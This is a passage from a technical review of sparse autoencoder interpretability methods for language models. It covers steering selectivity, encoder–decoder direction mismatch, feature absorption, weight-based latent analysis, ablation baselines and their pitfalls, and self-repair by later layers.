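For the steering test, Mueller and colleagues chose one latent for each concept value, such as "science", by its attribution to a probe on the last layer. They set it to five times its maximum and used last-layer probes to measure how every concept changed. Their selectivity score is

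selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

A second score, independence, compares how much a concept's own latent affects it with how much the latents for other concepts do. Mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 for every combination of model, SAE type and correlation in the results table except one, which reached 0.62. Mean independence was between 0.21 and 0.42. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so a latent that moved all eleven equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14. The chosen latents typically scored about twice that, and a few scored above 1.

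Each latent affected several concepts by itself, and correlation in the training data was not the main cause. For ReLU dictionaries on Pythia, mean selectivity was 0.30 whether the correlation was 0.1 or 0.9. The latents also did not interfere with one another, since steering two at once had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects (R² from 0.93 to 1.00).

The side effects could come from the dictionary or from the model. Science writing tends to be neutral in tone, and a model that has learned this may lower its estimate of positive sentiment when steered towards science, even if the latent represents only science. Setting a latent to five times its maximum may also cause side effects that natural activations would not. Whatever the cause, someone who had checked only the activations would have expected much cleaner steering.

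### From small models to large ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic data gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem. If an SAE can't recover features that are linear by construction, there is little hope that it can recover a language model's features, which may not be linear. This is a good reason to take failures on synthetic data seriously, but it doesn't show that they would be equally common in a language model. Bal's rates come from 22 features and two dictionaries, each trained once for the re-audit, and one was intentionally bad. Bal also presented features one at a time, which rarely happens in a language model.

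In larger models, it is easier to look for the mechanisms than to measure the rates. Latents do compete in GPT-2. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Latents closest to the TopK cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. But dropping out of a paraphrase is a much milder failure than never firing, and sometimes the paraphrase will have removed the wording that the latent tracks.

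Opposite directions also appear in language models, though not quite as in Bal's network. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that latents that fire very often tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, one for each side of an axis. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes ordinary SAEs as either splitting a contrast such as male and female into two latents or losing one side of it, and proposes letting a single latent take both negative and positive values.

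Bal also ran the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts, each defined by eight sentences that contained it and eight that did not. Because the true directions in GPT-2 are unknown, Bal used the difference between the average activities on the two sets of sentences and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that met this threshold. One of these latents never fired on its concept, and the median ablation specificity was 1.63, barely above the value for an ablation that affects everything equally. With a sample of seven, the true share of inert matches could be anywhere from under 1% to over half.

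## Comparing the direction a latent reads with the direction it writes

Some latents in Bal's toy network had nearly the right decoder direction and still never fired. This is possible because a latent fires according to its encoder direction eᵢ, which most SAEs learn separately from the decoder direction dᵢ. A label based on top-activating texts describes what happens along eᵢ, whereas ablation, patching and steering all change the model's activations along dᵢ. The two directions often differ noticeably, even in a latent that works as intended.

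### Overlapping features

Suppose a model represents two features along d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. If the first feature is present with strength a and the second with strength b, the model's activity is

x = a d₁ + b d₂ = (a + 0.6b, 0.8b)

To reconstruct x, the decoder should add a·d₁ for the first feature, so d₁ is the right direction for writing. It is a poor direction for reading, because an encoder that used d₁ would compute d₁ · x = a + 0.6b. On a text that contained only the second feature, it would report the first feature at 0.6b instead of zero. A negative offset could remove this false reading, but it would also lower every correct one.

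A better encoder direction has a product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. The only vector that satisfies both conditions is

e₁ = (1, −0.75)

It gives e₁ · x = a + 0.6b − 0.6b = a for any b. The length of e₁ is 1.25, so its cosine with d₁ is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

The vector e₁ reads the first feature perfectly but is the wrong vector for steering it. Because e₁ = 1.56 d₁ − 0.94 d₂, adding e₁ to the activity raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94. Adding d₁ raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

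If the directions of two features have cosine c, the ideal encoder direction for either feature has cosine √(1 − c²) with its decoder direction. The encoder and decoder directions are therefore close unless the features overlap a lot. At c = 0.2, their cosine is still 0.98. But a language model has thousands of features, and many small overlaps can add up. If there are more features than dimensions, the other features usually span the whole space, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them. A trained encoder will then have some interference, which is tolerable partly because the offset and the ReLU remove small false readings.

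### Measured cosines and their causes

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between eᵢ and dᵢ in public dictionaries for two language models. On Gemma-2-9B the average was about 0.8 across most layers and fell to about 0.55 in the early ones. On Llama-3.1-8B it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found an average of 0.57 in a dictionary of 9,216 latents. They had trained it on embeddings of about 153,000 abstracts of computer science papers, with each abstract summarised by a single vector. Two random directions in this 1,536-dimensional embedding space would almost always have a cosine within 0.1 of zero. The encoder and decoder directions are therefore clearly related but not interchangeable.

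If overlap is the cause, latents with close neighbours should have lower cosines. O'Neill and colleagues found this, but the correlation was weak. Overlap with the single nearest neighbour is a crude measure of interference from thousands of latents, so the weak correlation doesn't refute the explanation, though other explanations remain possible.

One of these is feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stops firing on particular cases and a more specific latent fires instead. In the public Gemma dictionaries, for example, a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on the word "short". *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduces the effect with four features at right angles to one another, so overlap between features can't be the cause. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly, with matching encoder and decoder directions.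 When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder direction gained a negative component along feature 1, which stopped it from firing when both features were present. The latent for feature 1 kept the correct encoder direction, but its decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. The SAE then needs one active latent instead of two when the features occur together, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the two features have weights of equal size in each mixed direction, both latents have an encoder–decoder cosine of 0.71.

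Forcing the encoder and decoder directions to be the same removed absorption in this experiment. It also did so in a version with ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The post did not test whether this would help in language models. Commenters disagreed about whether separate directions are a good idea. One quoted Bricken and colleagues, who had found that latents with similar decoder directions have encoder directions offset in a way that keeps them from responding to each other's features. The reply was that a difference between the two directions could equally be a symptom of absorption. A low cosine between the directions is consistent with both explanations. In the example with two overlapping features, the negative component of e₁ makes the latent more accurate, whereas in absorption the negative component makes the latent miss cases it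 should catch. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the latent fires on texts that contain both features.

A cosine near zero can also indicate a failed latent. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning* (Templeton, Batson and Henighan) describes a large cluster of latents in very wide dictionaries that fire extremely rarely and have no obvious interpretation. Nanda had found that their encoder directions were almost identical to one another, while their decoder directions were indistinguishable from random ones.

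The cosine doesn't show whether the model uses a latent, because it compares two parts of the dictionary and doesn't involve the weights of the model's later layers. The latent for capital letters in the recipe example could have a cosine of 1 and still have no effect, because no later layer reads the direction it writes, while a latent with a cosine of 0.5 could have a large effect. Once an intervention has fixed the latent's activation, the result depends only on dᵢ and on what the rest of the model does with it.

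A low cosine implies that evidence about what a latent reads may not apply to what it writes, or vice versa. The label can accurately describe when the latent fires but be misleading about what its decoder direction contains. For example, the absorbing latent for feature 1 fires on one feature and writes two. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists decoder directions, activation patterns and effects on the output as different things one might compare when matching latents between dictionaries. Some work on steering also gives each latent separate input and output scores.

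### Comparing latents with the model's weights

One can learn something about whether the model uses a latent by comparing each direction with the model's weights. Liu and Deng do this in four ways, each a matrix multiplication that doesn't require any text or running the model.

| Comparison | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with embedding | eᵢ · E(t) | Which input tokens t make the latent fire |
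| Decoder with unembedding | N(dᵢ) · U(t) | Which next tokens t the latent promotes |
| Decoder with queries | qᵢ = N(dᵢ) W_Q | How the latent changes where its own position attends |
| Decoder with keys | kᵢ = N(dᵢ) W_K | How the latent changes the attention its position receives |

Here E(t) is the embedding of token t, the vector the model first places in the residual stream for that token. U(t) is the column of the unembedding (output) matrix that produces the token's logit, so the second comparison is the logit lens. N is the model's rescaling step. Applying N to dᵢ alone is an approximation, because the model rescales the whole residual stream at once.

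The last two comparisons concern attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the product of query and key is largest. W_Q and W_K are the matrices that compute them for one head in the next layer. If latent i is active at one position and latent j at an earlier one, their contribution to the attention score, per unit of each activation, is roughly

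sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √m

where m is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys.

A list of top tokens is informative only if the tokens have something in common. Liu and Deng therefore set three conditions, and a latent that meets all three is called token-coherent here (their word is "semantic"). The ten highest-scoring tokens must be spelled similarly on average, their embeddings must point in similar directions, and the scores of the top 100 tokens must be concentrated on a few. One latent that passed, at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, had "freezer", "refrigeration", "chilled" and "coldest" among its top tokens.

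The cutoff for each condition is the median value at one chosen layer, which for the decoder side is about two-thirds of the way through the model. With these cutoffs, 25.6% of the latents in an average layer of Gemma-2-9B are token-coherent on the decoder side. This figure depends heavily on the percentile used, ranging from 10.0% at the 75th to 50.5% at the 25th, so it isn't a measure of how many latents have a meaning. Llama's cutoffs are also much more lenient than Gemma's in absolute terms, which makes percentages from the two models hard to compare.

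To check the conditions, Liu and Deng showed another language model the top five tokens for each sampled latent and asked whether the tokens shared one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This figure overstates the agreement across the whole dictionary, because the sample included only latents that met all three conditions or failed all three.

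The way coherence changes with depth is more robust than the percentages. In both Gemma models, coherent latents are common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end, on both the encoder and decoder sides. In Llama, coherent latents on the encoder side are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model, while on the decoder side their share rises from near zero at the start to more than half at the last layer.

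The models' embeddings explain much of this difference. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama uses two separate matrices. In Llama, an early-layer latent that detects the current token has an encoder direction close to that token's embedding, and the logit lens shows nothing. In Gemma, the same kind of latent would also appear to promote the token it detects. A logit-lens list from an early layer of Gemma may therefore describe the latent's input more than its effect.

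For attention, Liu and Deng simulated each latent acting as a query and dividing its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They classed a latent as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten latents. On average, 53.8% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 9.8% in Llama qualified. They classed a latent as a key hub if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than a quarter of their attention on average, which was true of 6.2% of latents in Gemma and 0.85% in Llama. But on real text only a small fraction of a dictionary is active at once, so a latent never competes with all the others. Llama's dictionary is also twice as large, which makes it harder for any one latent to stand out. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens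 and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama's layers don't alternate, and it doesn't show this pattern, so the weights do seem to reflect something real about how each model works.

### Checking the comparison by ablation

Liu and Deng then tested whether token-coherent latents affect the tokens on their lists. They sampled 100 such latents at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they used Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, to find the text on which it fires most strongly, and cut the text off at the token where the latent peaks. They set the latent's activation to zero and measured the change in the next-token logit of the top token on its list. The matched control was a latent from the same layer that failed all three conditions, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction whose length was within 5% of the original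 latent's. They found a control for 51 to 99 of the 100 latents, depending on the layer.

The token-coherent latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. If the other logits stay fixed, a change of 0.8 logits changes a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 0.13 by a factor of 1.14. The largest effects in both models came from the deepest layer sampled. But even at layer 5 of Gemma, which has more than thirty layers after it, the median was 1.4, so the later layers don't usually cancel what these latents write.

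This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, but the comparison with the controls exaggerates the difference. An ablation removes a vector whose length is the latent's activation times the length of its decoder direction, and Liu and Deng matched the controls only on decoder length. Each token-coherent latent was ablated on the prompt where it was most active, while its control only had to be active on that prompt. Ablating the token-coherent latents therefore probably removed larger vectors, and some of the gap must come from that. Matching the activations as well would show how much.

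An effect is easiest to find on the prompt that activates a latent most strongly. A latent that changes a logit by two at its maximum activation may change it very little at the activations it has on ordinary text, so the result is stronger evidence that each latent is necessary on one prompt than that the model relies on it. Liu and Deng also recorded the absolute size of the change, so a latent whose removal raised the logit of its top token would still have counted as a success.

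The test measured only the controls' effect on another latent's token, so the controls may not be inert. A latent with no coherent list of tokens might still affect the topic, the grammar or later tokens.

A similar ablation test of the attention comparisons covered 35 combinations of model, layer and role. Removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing its control did in 93% to 100% of pairs. For key hubs the figure was 88% to 98%, although the typical change in average attention from later positions was only about 0.001. The controls' activations were again unmatched, and the test measured only attention in the next layer, which can shift without changing what the model writes.

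None of these ablations tests the encoder side. Setting an activation to zero removes what the latent writes, but it doesn't show whether the predicted input tokens make the latent fire. Testing that requires running the model on those tokens. The match with embeddings also becomes less informative in later layers, because the residual stream there contains much more than the current token's embedding.

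### Effects that run through later layers

The impossibility result of Guo and colleagues does not apply to weight comparison or attribution, because both use more than activations and outputs. Weight comparison also takes little enough compute to apply to a whole dictionary at every layer.

Its main weakness is that it covers only direct paths. The slope of a logit along dᵢ, which attribution computes from the model's gradient, is a sum over every route from the latent to the output. The logit lens estimates only the route that goes straight along the residual stream to the output matrix. All the others pass through later attention or MLP layers. Liu and Deng's attention comparisons cover the first step of some of these routes, in the next layer only, and no comparison covers the MLP layers. In the middle of a model, many of these routes remain, so the lack of a coherent token list is weak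 evidence that a latent is inert.

The logit lens can miss a latent's effect even when no layers remain after it. Sun and colleagues studied latents at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, just before the output matrix. They found that fewer than 1% had encoder directions with more than a fifth of their length in a part of the space that barely affects this matrix's output. These latents mostly promoted uninterpretable tokens that were rare in the model's training data, so judging by the logit lens, they would seem to do nothing useful. But removing the activity along some of their decoder directions changed the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the next tokens. The effect was especially large for one pair of opposite latents, whose removal made the model more confident.

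The likely mechanism is the rescaling step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Activity in a direction that the output matrix ignores makes the vector longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else in it. The logits then move closer together and the probabilities even out. When Sun and colleagues repeated the ablation with the scaling factor frozen, most of the effect on entropy disappeared. Ablating other latents of this kind had almost no effect on entropy, and the logit lens would not have distinguished them from the latents that did affect it.

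A latent's weights also give some indication of how cleanly it will steer. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent each latent's effect on the logits was and how many latents in a later layer it disturbed. In GPT-2, the best single predictor was crowding, the average overlap between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours. Its rank correlation with the number of disturbed latents was 0.47, as expected if steering along one direction also moves the features that overlap with it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor of that number was the overall size of the latent's direct effect on the logits (0.46). In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest correlation for either outcome was between the length of the encoder direction and the consistency of the effect (0.35). Correlations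 of this size are useful for shortlisting latents but too weak to show how cleanly any one latent will steer. Because the best predictor differs between models, choosing one for a new model requires steering a sample of its latents first.

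## Switching off single latents in language models

Unlike the logit lens, ablation captures a latent's effect along every route to the output, because the model's later layers run on the changed activity and respond to it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record its output, along with its activity x at the dictionary's layer.
2. Encode x into activations, decode them into the reconstruction x̂, and store the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
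3. Set one latent's activation to zero or to a reference value and leave the others as they were.
4. Decode the altered activations and add the stored error back.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result.
6. Subtract the original output from the new one.

Step 4 yields the edited activity x′ defined earlier. The stored error is harder to handle when dictionaries sit at several layers at once, because ablating an early latent changes the activity that later dictionaries receive, and so changes their errors. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) inserted a dictionary after each of a Gemma model's 26 layers, computed the errors on the unaltered text and held them fixed. The model then gives its original outputs until someone ablates a latent, but fixing the errors blocks any effect that the ablation would have had through later errors.

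### Choosing the baseline

Mistakes in handling the reconstruction error usually happen in step 6. Suppose the activity is (5, 2), the dictionary reconstructs it as (4.6, 2.3), and one latent contributes (2.4, 1.8) to that reconstruction. Let the output be the first coordinate minus the second, a readout of (1, −1).

| Activity passed to the rest of the model | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 2) | 3.0 |
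| Original without the latent | (2.6, 0.2) | 2.4 |
| Reconstruction | (4.6, 2.3) | 2.3 |
| Reconstruction without the latent | (2.2, 0.5) | 1.7 |

The latent's effect is 2.4 − 3.0 = −0.6 with the error restored, and 1.7 − 2.3 = −0.6 without it. But comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activity gives 1.7 − 3.0 = −1.3. The extra −0.7 comes from dropping the reconstruction error and would appear for every latent in the dictionary. Switching off a latent that contributed (1, 1), which this readout ignores, would seem to lower the output by 0.7.

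Researchers use both consistent baselines. Guo and colleagues keep the reconstruction error, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) compares the ablated reconstruction with the full one. The two baselines give the same result in this example because the readout is linear. They can differ in a language model because the later layers may respond differently around x̂ than around x.

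### When the reconstruction changes the model's behaviour

How far the two baselines can diverge depends on how well the dictionary as a whole preserves the model's behaviour. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a formal test. They replace the activity at one layer with its reconstruction, drop the error, and derive an upper bound on the original model's loss:

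loss(original) ≤ loss(reconstruction) + g + Δη + margin

Here g is the average absolute difference in loss that the reconstruction causes. The reconstruction in the first term may use only latents that fired on a calibration text, η is the share of new texts that need other latents, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that is possible. The margin allows for sampling error. A layer passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. (One can measure the original model's loss directly, so the bound is useful only as a test of the dictionary.)

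In Llama-3-8B, layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of test data, although layer 16 missed by less than 0.1 bits. Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 passed. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's only 0.8% of the time, and its loss rose from 5.3 to 15.7 bits. With the reconstruction at layer 30, the tokens matched 67% of the time and the loss was 6.2 bits. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and the layers after them amplified their errors. GPT-2 showed much less difference between layers.

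The early failures may be partly due to the setup. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal let 64 latents fire at a time in every dictionary, but the Llama dictionary was trained with 192. At layer 30, allowing 128 instead of 64 cut the test data needed to pass from about 5,000 sequences to 1,000. A dictionary can also pass without reconstructing the model's activations accurately. Layer 20 passed, although its reconstruction preserved the model's top choice only 36% of the time.

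Ablating a latent inside a reconstruction like the one at layer 4 would test a broken model. Restoring the error repairs the output, but the error may contain much of what the model uses, and no latent represents that part. If ablating a latent has no effect, the error may be carrying the same information. There is evidence that errors carry information the model needs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted Pythia-70M's choice between singular and plural verbs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports a similar experiment on Gemma-2-2B, in which removing these errors from a circuit destroyed its performance, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the middle-to-late layers brought it back completely.

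A dictionary can score well on the usual measure of quality, the share of variance it explains, and still reconstruct activations poorly outside a single direction. Many models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at a few token positions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these put 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for that model explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

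### Zero, a mean or a resampled value

Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. A dictionary can reconstruct a large value along one direction with a single latent that points that way, or with several that point partly that way and cancel in other directions. Suppose the activation is (12, 0), and two latents with decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) each fire at 10. They contribute (6, 8) and (6, −8), which add up to (12, 0). Setting the first latent to zero leaves (6, −8), which removes half of a signal the model uses and adds −8 along a direction where the activation was zero.

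Delisle and Tan tested which of these changes causes the damage. For the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects, they removed only the part of each contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the full effect on the model's loss, so most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation.

Such latents depend on how training happened to divide the signal. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in a dictionary trained from a different random start, compared with 47% of all latents. The result depends heavily on the replacement value:

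| Replacement for the latent's activation | Top 50 with a match, GPT-2 | Top 50 with a match, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5% | 6% |
| Its average | 4% | 2% |
| A random draw from all its activations, zeros included | 4% | 0% |
| A random positive draw, only where it fires | 83% | 27.5% |
| The same, drawn from similar token positions | 87% | 42.5% |

For a latent that rarely fires, the average and most random draws are close to zero, so the first three rules have nearly the same effect. The last two keep the latent active, which preserves more of the cancellation. In GPT-2, the match rates for zero and for positive draws differ so much that their lists of 50 latents can share at most 11.

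The rules also test different things. Setting a latent to zero tests what its firing contributes, while a positive draw tests whether it matters how strongly the latent fires. Zero is the more direct test of whether a latent is necessary, but it needs a check for cancellation. Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out latents that align even slightly with the dominant direction. This removed 2.3% of GPT-2's latents and lowered the average effect of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats (the natural-log unit of loss). The corrected list was also more useful for switching a model between "is" and "are". Patching five latents from the original top 50 never made the switch in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen, while using the corrected list made it in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. The two Gemma models they tested, where the dominant direction is weaker, did not have this problem.

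### Positions and outputs

A latent can fire at several tokens of a prompt. If it is ablated only at the last one, attention can still carry forward its contributions from earlier tokens. Ablating it everywhere measures the model's total dependence on it but doesn't show at which tokens the model depends on it. Marks and colleagues treat each latent at each position as a separate unit, and sum its effects over positions when their texts don't share a template. Guo and colleagues ablate at every position except the first, where massive activations often occur. Leaving out the first position reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but hardly changes that share in Qwen.

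The choice of output measure matters just as much. A single logit is easy to connect to a latent's label, but it can change without affecting the next-token probabilities, as when an ablation lowers every logit by 1. The difference between two logits, such as those of "are" and "is", is unaffected by such a uniform shift. A divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after ablation captures any change in them, including changes unrelated to the label. Task accuracy changes only if the effect is large enough to change an answer, so ablating a latent can shift the logits without affecting accuracy.

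### A test on latents for single words

The best latents to test by ablation are those whose labels leave little room for interpretation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million latents in public dictionaries for six models, looking for ones tied to a single word or word form, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle". The dictionaries came from three families: GemmaScope (which they group with an older GPT-2 collection), LlamaScope, and dictionaries trained with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

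Their first search used activations and found almost no such latents in LlamaScope, 46 times fewer than in GemmaScope for models of similar size. For the ablations, they instead chose latents whose decoder direction had a cosine above 0.2 with some token's input embedding and was much closer to that embedding than to any other. By this criterion, the gap between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B is only about twofold, so most of the 46-fold difference seems to come from how they searched.

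They ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it fired, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's token. As controls for each latent, they used other latents from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of its own. Liu and Deng did not require this of their controls. Removing the single-token latents did more damage than removing their controls, even among the quarter with the weakest activations.

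Testing every layer separately gave 208 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about ten would look significant by chance. Cho and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/208. This limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The drop was significant in 178 of the 208 layers, of which perhaps nine could be false positives.

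| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Token's rank roughly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
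| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

### Significant effects that are very small

A statistically significant drop in the logit can be far too small to matter. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, the average change was −0.006, which lowers a token's odds by 0.6%. It was still clearly significant, because with 141 latents and controls that barely change the logit, even a tiny difference is enough if it is consistent.

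Cho and colleagues counted how many latents moved their token's logit by more than 0.1 when ablated, which changes the token's odds by about 10%. In a pooled sample of 26,594 latents from all six models, 58% of latents for numbers and digits did so, as did 38% of those for function words and 13% of those for content nouns, which made up half the sample. So ablating most of these latents had almost no effect on their token's logit, even though their labels were about as simple as possible.

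A separate check on Llama-3.1-8B gave a much higher figure, 69.7% of 2,872 latents. Both figures can be true because Llama's median in the table is far from the others. It is −0.374, so more than half of Llama's latents must pass the threshold, while the medians of the other six pairs are between −0.002 and −0.027. The paper doesn't give the make-up of the pooled sample, but if it includes all of Llama's latents, they are 11% of it and add only about 7.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The high figure isn't typical of LlamaScope, since the DeepSeek model's median is about as small as Gemma's.

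These effects are much smaller than those Liu and Deng found by ablating each latent on the prompt that activates it most strongly. Cho and colleagues instead averaged each latent's effect over all the places where it fires in ordinary text. The two groups also chose their latents differently, but the comparison suggests that tests at peak activation greatly overstate a latent's usual effect.

These latents may still affect the model's output despite the small effects, because the test may have measured the wrong logit. If a latent fires on the word "Manhattan", the logit for "Manhattan" at that position reflects how likely the model is to write "Manhattan" next, repeating the word. The model may instead be using the latent to predict "Project" or "skyline", which this test wouldn't detect.

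The selection rule creates the opposite problem because it picks latents whose decoder directions point towards a token's embedding. In Gemma, the embedding matrix also produces the logits, so removing such a vector lowers the token's logit almost by construction. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the single-token latents with other latents that pointed as closely as possible towards the same token. The single-token latents still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers tested. But in the four Llama layers, the controls produced 35% to 69% of the single-token effect, even though they were usually much less well aligned with the token. Alignment therefore explains part of the effect, at least in Llama.

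### Damage in early and late layers

In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit of its token 13 times as much as ablating one in the first quarter with GemmaScope, and 30 times as much with BatchTopK. Cho and colleagues also measured disruption to later layers by applying the logit lens at each one and looking for changes in the score of the latent's token. Across the two smaller Gemma models, early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as late ones. They conclude that early latents mainly support later computation, while late ones shape the output directly.

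The first result is expected, since a late latent has few layers left to dilute its effect. The second is harder to interpret because the totals appear to add up changes over all later layers. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has about nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter, which could account for most of the difference. The rise in direct damage also does not appear in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average change was −1.83 at layer 1, between about −0.4 and −1.0 through most of the middle layers, and −0.11 at layer 30.

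### GemmaScope and LlamaScope

Cho and colleagues' main conclusion is that a latent's causal role depends on the dictionary family. With GemmaScope and BatchTopK, ablations at 92% to 100% of the layers tested significantly disturbed at least one later layer. With LlamaScope, the figures were 31% for Llama and 34% for DeepSeek. The last column of the table shows how often a token's logit-lens rank at the ablated layer stayed within twice its original value. For LlamaScope, these figures were 96% and 98%, which is why Cho and colleagues describe its latents as redundant, with other latents making up for the missing one.

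Two observations count against this interpretation. The rank is read at the same layer as the ablation, before any later layer could compensate, so it shows only that the remaining activity still favours the token about as much as before. Llama's latents also had by far the largest effect on the final logits, which would be surprising if they were redundant. A simpler explanation is that the selection rule used Llama's input matrix, while the logit lens uses its separate output matrix, so a latent can closely match a token's embedding but have little effect on that token's logit-lens rank. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation.

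The abstract describes the contrast as occurring on the same base model, but they used LlamaScope only on Llama and DeepSeek, and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. Differences between the models could therefore explain the contrast. Two further comparisons were within Gemma. In 627 pairs of latents matched by token, BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers more than GemmaScope latents and had a slightly larger effect on the token's rank. In 142 pairs at one layer, latents from dictionaries with JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold, also used by GemmaScope) had larger effects than latents from TopK dictionaries. The activation function alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences between families. The remaining possible explanations are the training data, the dictionary's size and other details of training.

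Even within one model, the effect of ablating a latent can depend on the choice of dictionary. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", changed the token's logit by −0.38 with GemmaScope and −2.72 with BatchTopK. The effect also shrank as sparsity decreased. In TopK dictionaries of the same size at layer 1, the average change was −0.152 when 25 latents could fire at a time and −0.036 when 100 could. This is probably because, with more latents active, several carry information about the same token, and removing one leaves the others in place.

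## Why switching off a latent can give the wrong answer

Ablating a latent can leave the output unchanged even though the model was using it, or damage the output for reasons unrelated to the latent's label. Researchers have worked out how several of these errors arise, but much of their evidence comes from attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself, rather than from SAE latents.

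### Compensation by later layers

When an ablation changes the residual stream, later layers can respond in a way that restores part of what the ablation removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect, called self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later layer. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

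Many later-layer heads in several families of models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Part of it came from the rescaling step before the output matrix. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual stream, so dividing by its size makes everything else in it larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

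Another part of the self-repair came from neurons that cancel some of what an earlier component writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 that lowers the logit of the token the model is already predicting, and attributes 39% of self-repair in one setting to this suppression.

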